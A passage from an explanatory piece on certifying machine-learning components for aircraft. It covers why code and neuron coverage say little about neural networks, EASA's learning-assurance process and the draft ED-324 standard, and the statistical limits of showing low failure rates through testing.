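Measuring coverage can expose mistakes that the tests miss. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is "A, and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer types B where A should be. All four tests give the right answers, but coverage is incomplete because a false B makes the faulty code's whole result false and hides the effect of everything else. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

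### What full coverage misses in ordinary code

Full MC/DC doesn't guarantee that even one decision is right. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes A and (B or C). TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT all still give the expected answers, and they achieve full MC/DC of the faulty line. But if the self-test fails while the main sensor is healthy, the display draws no X and the pilots keep trusting it. Replacing TFT with FTT, which also isolates C when paired with FTF, would expose the mistake. A tester working from the requirement would probably try a failed self-test with healthy sensors anyway, but full MC/DC doesn't require that test.

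Problems may also appear when parts that pass separately work together. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which one line computes A = B or C, and the next computes E = A and D. Three tests, with B, C and D set to TFT, FTF and FFT, give each line full MC/DC. But C is true only in the test where D is false, so no test shows C affecting the final result E. In a real program, different teams may be responsible for the two lines. DO-178C has a separate objective for how components exchange data and control one another, which partly addresses this problem.

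This kind of coverage shows which code ran, but little about the values it ran with. The number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 flight 501 would have counted as covered after one run with a small number. Tracing would not necessarily have removed the alignment function that contained the conversion, because that function could be traced to an inherited requirement.

Tracing and code coverage don't detect wrong requirements. Holloway and Graydon warn that if software developers are given bad requirements, following DO-178C may simply produce a correct implementation of them. Complete trace links and full code coverage for MCAS would have confirmed that the software pushed the nose down as specified.

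It is also surprisingly hard to explain why this mix of activities should be enough. Holloway and Graydon recall that the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the standard's objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each objective belongs to a given level. The main evidence that the mix is enough is therefore aviation's record with hand-written software.

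### One input covers a whole network

The program that runs a frozen neural network repeats the same few lines of code for every node. These lines compute the weighted sum and replace a negative total with zero. The same lines run whether the camera image shows a clear horizon or fog.

The only decisions in such a program are when to stop a loop and whether a total is negative. Because the network has thousands of nodes, both decisions usually come out true and false many times while the program processes a single image. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. One test can therefore achieve full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC.

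*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a neural network's nodes, or neurons, to some degree.

Statement coverage shows little about whether a neural network works, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure. Replacing all of a trained network's weights with random numbers leaves the program unchanged, and the same image still runs the same statements. Coverage is 100 per cent in both cases, although the trained network finds the horizon and the other produces nonsense.

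Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a neural network's layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that can be traced to specific requirements, and neither do the individual lines of its code. He adds that full code coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement or a shortage of data. In ordinary software, measuring coverage often does reveal a missing requirement, because the omission tends to leave some code untested.

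Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows developers to verify separately from the program. The developers would have to verify all the behaviour the file's contents produce, which is practical for a small table of settings but not for a large network.

They found a way to meet the standard only at level D, the lowest level that requires any real work. In their scheme, engineers train the network during system design and then hand it to the software developers, who treat it as a set of low-level requirements. From level C upward, the developers would have to trace these requirements and show that the tests cover them, which they cannot do. Level D requires neither of these, nor structural coverage, so the scheme satisfies the standard without showing that the network is free of unintended behaviour. That may be acceptable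 where a failure would be minor, but the scheme cannot be used to certify a primary attitude display.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have tried to rescue the idea by measuring what happens inside the network. The first such measure was neuron coverage, which came with a testing tool called DeepXplore in 2017. The tester picks a threshold, runs the tests and counts the neurons whose output exceeded it at least once:

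neuron coverage = neurons that exceeded the threshold in some test ÷ all neurons

Neuron activity, unlike code coverage, usually differs between one image and a thousand. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still draws the analogy with code. It argues that running more statements makes a tester more likely to find a coding problem, and that neuron activity should show whether the inputs have passed through all possible cases.

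Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. Two images can give full neuron coverage if each activates a different half of the neurons. But the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together, and even 1,000 neurons that are simply on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. No requirement specifies what an individual neuron is for, so when the tests leave one uncovered, developers can't tell whether a test or a requirement is missing. They also can't treat the neuron as dead code, because an image they haven't tried may activate it.

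Later measures look more closely at the activity. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe more than a dozen, among them:

- k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach;
- boundary coverage, which looks for outputs outside the expected range;
- top-k coverage, which records the k most active neurons in each layer;
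- surprise coverage, which measures how far the activity differs from that on the training data, and counts how many bands of difference the tests reach.

All of these measures distinguish between test sets. For certification, a higher score should also mean that the tests are better at finding faults, but the evidence for that is poor. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage, the original measure, can produce less natural inputs, and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection. Other studies in the summary found that higher coverage does not always go with a better network, and that coverage-based testing often does worse than adversarial methods, which search for small changes to an input that cause the network to make errors.

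The most ambitious successor is neural coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no threshold to choose. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j ÷ m²

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The total is the sum over all layers. In the trials by Yuan and colleagues, it outperformed the earlier measures.

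Kim and colleagues object that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because additional tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the ±5 pair runs first and 100 if the ±10 pair does.

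To see whether this matters on real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. On the larger ImageNet pictures the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. They also found that the last layer always supplied more than 89 per cent of the score, so it barely reflects the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

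In the original trials, Yuan and colleagues had assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same, reasoning that the altered images reveal no faults. Kim and colleagues then tested this assumption by making 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately planted faults, and counting how many each set of images detected. The ordinary images detected 44 and the altered ones 46.

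A difference of two mutants on one data set undermines the assumption that altered images are worse, which part of the evidence for NLC relies on. It doesn't show that they are better. The experiment did not measure how well coverage scores predict the number of mutants detected, which is what a regulator would want to know. Kim and colleagues complain that most studies in the field count only adversarial examples as faults, and that nobody has assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults to test against.

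Work on such measures continues, and a survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), draws on studies of recurrent networks and question answering as well as images. Perhaps the most promising result in the review by Kim and colleagues is for a method that does not use the tested network's neurons. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) used a second network to reduce each input to a few features, and counted which combinations of features the tests contained. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the second network also learns its features from data, so it may have no feature for a kind of weather missing from that data.

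## Training data and the development process

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because the network's behaviour comes from its training data. European regulators and much of the aviation industry have therefore extended development assurance to the data and the training, which they call learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise to inputs that were not in its training data and be robust to small disturbances and adverse conditions.

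This definition closely follows the one for ordinary software, but "error" has a wider meaning. If an aircraft will fly over snow and the training images contain no snow, that is an error in the learning process, even if all the code is correct.

Engineers usually draw the development of ordinary systems as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to design and code, and the right side goes back up through tests against each layer. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, adapted the drawing to machine learning in a joint project that ended in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, a W made of two Vs. In the first V, engineers go from requirements through data to training, then verify the trained network. In the second, they convert the network for the flight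 computer, then verify it there and in the rest of the system.

### Requirements, domain and labels

The process starts with ordinary system requirements, some of which engineers allocate to the learned component. In aviation, this component includes both the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs. For the camera network that reports attitude, it would include the code that crops each image and adjusts its brightness. If that code works differently in the aircraft than it did during training, the same network can give different answers.

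The requirements also define the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as visibility, terrain and angles of pitch and roll. Defining it is meant to catch conditions that developers would otherwise overlook. For example, if nobody thinks of rain on the camera window, nobody will collect images with rain on it, and the network's response to such images will be an unplanned result of its training on other images.

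Developers then derive requirements for the data. EASA expects these to cover completeness, accuracy and correct labels, among other things, and developers to verify the data against them. When collecting data, developers try to address gaps and biases. Labelling errors can also cause unintended behaviour, because they put wrong answers in the training examples.

A few random mistakes in the labels may do little harm, but systematic ones can teach the network a wrong rule. Suppose the developers label each image with the roll angle from the aircraft's attitude sensor, but its readings reach the recorder 200 milliseconds late. The labels are right in steady flight, but when the aircraft rolls at 10 degrees per second, every label is wrong by 2 degrees, and the network learns to give roll angles that lag behind the true ones. Testing will not reveal this if the test labels come from the same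 recorder, because they contain the same error. The developers need an independent check, such as measuring the horizon by hand in a sample of images.

### How much data a domain needs

Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain. One way to check is to divide each parameter of the domain into bands, treat every combination of bands as a cell, and count the images in each cell. For the camera network, the count might grow as follows if the developers want 100 images per cell:

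| Parameter added | Bands | Cells so far | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Terrain | 5 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Height of the sun | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Season | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Pitch | 6 | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| Roll | 12 | 28,800 | 2.88 million |
| Altitude | 5 | 144,000 | 14.4 million |
| State of the camera window | 4 | 576,000 | 57.6 million |

A camera that takes ten images a second would collect 57.6 million of them in 1,600 hours, but consecutive images are nearly identical. If the developers keep only one image every ten seconds, they need 160,000 hours of flight to collect that many. Aircraft also spend very unequal amounts of time in different cells. If a combination occurs in one image in 100 million, a random collection of 57.6 million images has a 56 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

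Developers can reduce the problem by excluding impossible cells, flying into rare conditions on purpose or generating artificial images, although a network may respond differently to artificial images than to real ones. They can also settle for covering every pair of bands instead of every combination. Roll and pitch have the most pairs, 12 × 6 = 72, so this takes at least 72 images and perhaps not many more. But then the data may contain no example of three conditions that cause trouble only together, such as a low sun, a wet window and a steep bank.

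Even a full cell can lack important cases. In clear air over a coast, a sloping bank of cloud can look like the horizon, and cloud shape isn't among the eight parameters. If 1 per cent of the possible images in a cell contain such a false horizon, the chance that 100 independent images include none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. If the same were true of all 576,000 cells, about 210,000 of them would have no example. The network may still cope if it has learned about false horizons from neighbouring cells, but counting images in each cell can't establish whether it has. Adding cloud shape as a ninth parameter would help, but developers would first have to recognise that it matters, and adding it would multiply the number of cells again.

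Data are representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in operation, which is not the same as being complete. Suppose that the network is badly wrong in 0.1 per cent of clear images and 5 per cent of hazy ones, and that 2 per cent of flying is in haze. The error rate is then about 0.2 per cent on representative data and 2.55 per cent on data with equal numbers of clear and hazy images. The balanced data are better for learning about haze, but they give a misleading error rate unless the developers weight the results by how often haze occurs. EASA has sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for assessing completeness and representativeness.

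### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate networks, and the test set to evaluate the one they choose. (Elsewhere in aviation, "validation" means checking that requirements are right.) Keeping the sets separate is meant to prevent leakage, in which information from the test set influences the network or the choice of network and makes the test result look too good.

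Leakage can be hard to notice. If developers assign images to the three sets at random, two images taken a tenth of a second apart may be split between the training and test sets. The network can then do well on the test by memorising near-duplicates of the test images. Assigning all of each flight's images to a single set prevents this, though flights from the same airport may still have a lot in common.

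Repeated use of the test set causes a subtler kind of leakage. Suppose developers try 20 networks on 1,000 test images, and every network has a true error rate of 1 per cent. Each will make about ten errors on average, but if their errors are independent, the best scorer will typically make about five by chance and so appear twice as good as it is. Cima and colleagues therefore keep the test set out of the cycle of training and validation and use it to evaluate a single trained model. They allow developers to evaluate several models on it, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantees about performance on new inputs.

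### Training and the first verification

Before training starts, developers decide how to measure performance, which network designs to try, how to choose among them and which computers and software to use. Deciding in advance leaves them less able to pick whichever measure makes the result look best.

During training, a network can learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in the world. For example, if most of the images with a steep nose-up pitch come from take-offs at one airport, the network may associate that airport's buildings with a steep climb, and report a climb when the aircraft is flying level past them. If the test images come from the same take-offs, relying on this association will improve the test score.

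Developers may catch this when they verify the trained network. EASA expects them to evaluate it on independent data that reflect operational conditions, examine how it responds to noise and unusual situations, and quantify how much worse it may perform on new inputs than on the training data. They can check the results for each airport separately. They can also use heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and may notice that the buildings matter more than the horizon. If they cannot fully understand the network's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

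The developers pass the failure cases they find to the safety assessment, much as programmers do with derived requirements. This step in the process comes closest to supporting innocuity, but it covers only the failures that the developers' data and analysis reveal.

A further step is to verify the data and the learning independently, to confirm that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet their requirements. EASA also expects records that link each version of the model to the data and training runs that produced it. These records help engineers find the cause of a strange output, but they do not replace the trace links of ordinary software.

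### Moving the network to the flight computer

Developers usually train a network on large computers that could not go into an aircraft, then convert it to run on a smaller one. The conversion can change its behaviour. For example, to save memory, developers might round weights between −1 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/127. A weight of 0.003 then becomes zero. If a node has 1,000 inputs equal to 1, all with that weight, their weighted sum falls from 3 to 0. In practice, developers convert networks more carefully than this, but many small changes can still add up.

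*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) starts from a description of the trained model that omits details needed only for training, such as the loss function. Developers implement this description on the flight computer and show that the properties they rely on still hold. If a property no longer holds, they have to correct the implementation.

Comparing average accuracy before and after conversion can miss changes in a network's behaviour. The network might misclassify ten images in 1,000 before conversion and a different ten afterwards. Its accuracy would be the same, but a safety assessment done before conversion would not have covered the new failures.

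The final steps are verification on the flight computer and integration into the system. Engineers check running time and memory use, as for any program, and whether the network still performs as required. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that examining hardware and software items separately cannot verify that the installed model matches the trained one, so engineers have to assess this after integration. Under EASA's guidance, if the hardware later changes, engineers must analyse which evidence remains valid.

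### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. It opened the first, on systems that assist people, for comment in April 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, extended the guidance to systems that work with people and make some decisions under their oversight (EASA, 2026). EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also adds advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

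The concept papers are guidance rather than rules. For early applications, EASA turns their objectives into special conditions for the individual project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA initially accepts only components that are trained by supervised learning before use and include no items at design assurance levels A or B. This would exclude the camera network if it supplied the pilots' primary attitude displays. A manufacturer also can't claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

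EASA is developing formal rules under task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology.

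Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but EASA had not yet issued it in September. Until EASA completes this work, applicants have to agree much of the detail project by project.

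### The draft industry standard

EASA's rules will state what applicants must achieve, and an industry standard may give them an accepted way to achieve it. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart in this work, set up a joint committee in 2019 that includes regulators, companies and universities. Its draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that the standard will be recognised as a means of complying with the European framework.

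The draft follows the W-shaped process, after which existing software and hardware standards, including DO-178C, apply to the finished design. SAE International and EUROCAE set out the draft's limits in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The first issue covers only supervised learning on components that do not change in service, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. Manufacturers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment assigns a level higher than C. The number of objectives and the evidence required depend on the level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

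Publication of ED-324 has slipped more than once. An older version of EUROCAE's page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, had opened a European consultation and was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's current *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives 7 December as the date of the working group's next meeting. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

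EASA was concerned that the delay might make the standard too late to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would also recognise the standard only if it covered both aircraft and air traffic management, addressed development from end to end and reflected experience from a wide range of projects.

A network can meet its performance threshold and still make all its errors during one landing. The committee's presentation therefore deserves caution where it calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The committee relies on the safety assessment and the system around the network to deal with such clusters of errors. That is reasonable for functions whose failure would be minor or major, but it makes the quality of the safety assessment at least as important as the development process.

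### Process or product

The FAA has a more basic objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that it considers the draft too focused on the development process and not enough on evaluating the finished model. At meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence about the deployed system. Applied to the camera network, they might look like this:

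| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Average difference from the labelled pitch |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Results in approved weather, and in fog outside the domain |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error when the model is in use | Error on flights absent from the training data |
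| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A range within which the true pitch should lie, with a stated probability |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Change in reported pitch when an image gets slightly darker |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Number of images in each cell of the domain |

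The argument for the FAA's emphasis on the finished network is that passengers fly with that network, and a careful process can still produce a bad one. Two teams could follow the same plan with the same data and get networks that fail on different images, because training starts from arbitrary weights. Their process records would look equally good. Learned components also have no long service record to support confidence in the process.

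*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can certify that a network is correct across a large input space. The meaning of a test result also depends on how the developers produced it. If the labels lag by 200 milliseconds, or if the training set contains images nearly identical to those in the test set, a high score is misleading. An examiner cannot detect this from the score alone, so they have to know where the data came from and who used it for what. EASA similarly states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

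The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, a property of the development data that nobody can determine from the finished weights. EASA requires measured performance on independent data and evidence of robustness, which are facts about the product. The remaining dispute is over how much credit a manufacturer should get for completing the process. Conventional software warrants a great deal, but there is little reason yet to be as generous with neural networks. Process evidence is necessary for interpreting the tests, but it cannot make up for poor results or missing tests.

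Some of the disagreement may be about what "learning assurance" means. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, makes the developers of the training software responsible for learning assurance and the developers of the model responsible for its behaviour. EASA's definition of learning assurance covers both the training software and the model's behaviour. Anyone using the narrower definition will find that learning assurance shows little about the network installed in the aircraft.

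If the agencies do not agree, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same component, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear would make many uses of machine learning too expensive. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US industry group, argues in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that regulators should instead judge the safety of the whole system and not regulate the model itself. It adds that a learned component should face no stricter safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk.

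This fits the way aviation rules are written, but engineers still need evidence about the model. To judge an aircraft in which a camera network drives each attitude display, they need to know how often the networks err, how large the errors are and whether both networks would misread the same cloud bank.

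## Testing and failure statistics

The most direct way to find out how often a component fails is to run it on inputs like those it will receive in service and count the failures. Testers need only its inputs and outputs, so the method works for neural networks as well as hand-written code. It also produces a failure rate, which neither code coverage nor a careful development process can supply. But showing that the failure rate is low takes a very large number of tests.

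### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a component fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the component fails at most three times in 1,000. If it fails once in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

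Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95 per cent confidence means a component worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this component is good enough, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

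The same formula works for hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate, t hours without one give a bound of 3/t per hour. For the targets that apply to large aircraft, this means:

| Severity class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
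| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last column assumes that the 100 units meet different conditions. A hundred copies that replay the same flight count as one.

Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) puts the practical limit of realistic random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴. Testing alone could therefore support a claim about a function whose failure would be minor, and perhaps, with enough simulators, one whose failure would be major.

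### The arguments of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli started from a slightly stricter requirement, a probability of 10⁻⁹ that a system fails during a ten-hour flight. A test of one such system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before a failure, and a test of ten at once would run for 114,000 years. They then examined two ways around the problem.

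One approach was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as developers repeatedly test it until it fails and then fix the bug. In one of six experimental programs, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough for a control system that handles ten inputs a second. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

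Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in a single hour could be as high as 1 per cent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't confirm independence at the level that matters, because a century of testing would probably not reveal that two versions fail together once in ten million hours.

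Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such joint failures occur partly because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, another version is therefore more likely to fail on it too. The same should apply to two camera networks given an image of a cloud bank that resembles the horizon, even if different teams trained them.

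They also asked what a clean run should make someone believe. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After seeing 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer would give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To give it an even chance of another billion, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

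Both papers argue that nobody can establish this level of reliability by testing before the software enters service. They do not claim that software cannot be that reliable. Some engineers concluded that failure probabilities for software were a waste of effort, and others that aviation's standard had been right not to require them. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because people who disagree about which development practices are better are really disagreeing about how often the resulting systems will fail. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

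### Evidence from before the tests

Under Littlewood and Strigini's argument, the only remaining option is to begin with a strong and justified belief that the software is reliable. The obvious source of that belief is the development process, which does not yield a failure rate. Rushby notes that DO-178B has 57 objectives at level C and 65 at level B, while the corresponding failure rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, but nobody can say how eight more objectives would produce that hundredfold reduction.

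He adopts a suggestion by Littlewood that careful development is evidence of perfection, meaning that the software will never fail however long it operates. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness because it also requires the requirements to be right. Assessors may refuse to believe that a program is perfect but accept that it probably is. Perfect software contributes nothing to the risk, so

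P(failure) = P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine such a belief with a clean record. Let P be the prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q its probability of failure per demand if it does. After n demands without failure, the probability that it handles m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

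Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses whichever value makes the result lowest. This is a moderate value, because a large q would almost certainly have made the software fail already, and a tiny q would hardly matter in future.

Suppose an aircraft type has flown ten million hours without a dangerous failure of its hand-written display software, and treat each hour as one demand. If engineers can justify P = 0.9, the worst value of q for the next ten million hours is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Faulty software of that kind would have had a 49 per cent chance of surviving the first ten million hours and a 24 per cent chance of surviving all twenty million. The result is

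(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.24) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 0.97

Other starting beliefs and a longer future give quite different answers:

| Belief before the clean record | Next 10 million hours without failure | Next 100 million hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion (the 1993 formula) | 50% | 9% |
| P = 0.9 | at least 97% | at least 93% |

The improvement is large, but almost all of it comes from the 0.9 probability of perfection, P. The further ahead engineers look, the closer the guaranteed figure gets to P. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that the evidence needed to justify such a number is not widely available. A single dangerous failure also reduces P to zero, which they consider a merit because people do ground a supposedly flawless product when it fails.

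Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst about whatever the assessor has no evidence for. Without this assumption, a prior that looks cautious can still lead to optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor's prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. This prior gives so much weight to very unreliable software that a few successes rule most of it out. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three broad ranges and assumed the worst within each. The number of demands required rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

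This approach is mostly unavailable for learned components. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, restrict it to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A camera network that has misread one test image is known to be imperfect. Its developers could count only longer misreadings as failures, but they would still need to justify P from experience with similar networks. Even if five earlier networks from the same process had all been free of such failures, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods would give an assessor with no other information a probability of only 6/7 that the sixth would be too.

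### The assumptions behind the bound

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent, the test conditions match those in service, and somebody can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. All three assumptions can fail for ordinary software, and learned components make each harder to satisfy.

Independence fails most obviously with video. Suppose the camera network processes ten images a second and gets through ten hours of flight, or 360,000 images, without a misreading. If each image counts as a trial, the bound is one misreading in 120,000 images. But a misleading bank of cloud stays in view for a while, so one wrong image is likely to follow another. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing all n tests becomes

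(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small p and large n, the tests provide about as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent tests. If misreadings last 30 seconds on average, λ is 299/300 and the ten hours are equivalent to only 1,200 independent tests. The bound is then one image in 400, which is 300 times weaker than if all the tests were independent.

Even that may be too optimistic, because if the ten hours consist of five flights in different weather, it may be fairer to count flights than hours. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 0.45, so five clean flights cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a network that misreads something on 45 per cent of flights.

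λ is usually unknown too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* finds that when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may have to become less confident in the software as the run of failure-free tests gets longer. Excellent software would produce a very long run without failures, but so would poor software whose failures come in rare, long clusters.

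Test conditions must also match those in service. Weighting the results can correct a wrong mix of clear and hazy images, but it cannot make up for a condition missing from the tests. Suppose the network misreads one image in 10,000 over bare ground and one in 50 over snow. Summer test flights would measure an error rate of 0.01 per cent. If a tenth of the images in service show snow, the true rate is about 0.21 per cent, 21 times as high, and more summer flights would not reveal this.

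For physical parts, engineers can often fill such gaps by reasoning, for example, that a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) attributes the success of limited testing for physical parts to this continuity, and finds that limited testing of machine learning cannot give compelling evidence for all conditions. Limited testing has the same weakness for software in general, because a particular combination of inputs can cause a failure where a more extreme combination would not.

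Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and many neural network tasks lack a convenient one. For a routine that rejects old sensor values, a tester can work out the correct answer from the requirement, but for a photograph of a hazy horizon, the tester needs another instrument or a person to provide it. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million would take at least three million images. Checking them by hand at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years for one person.

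If the oracle notices only a fraction d of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), so missing half of the errors only doubles the bound. An oracle that shares the network's mistake is more dangerous, like the late recorder that supplied both the training labels and the test labels. Then d is zero for that error, and even a million clean tests provide no evidence about it. Faster computers do not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that simulation had made very long test runs feasible, but that doubts about the simulator and the oracle then limited what those runs could establish.

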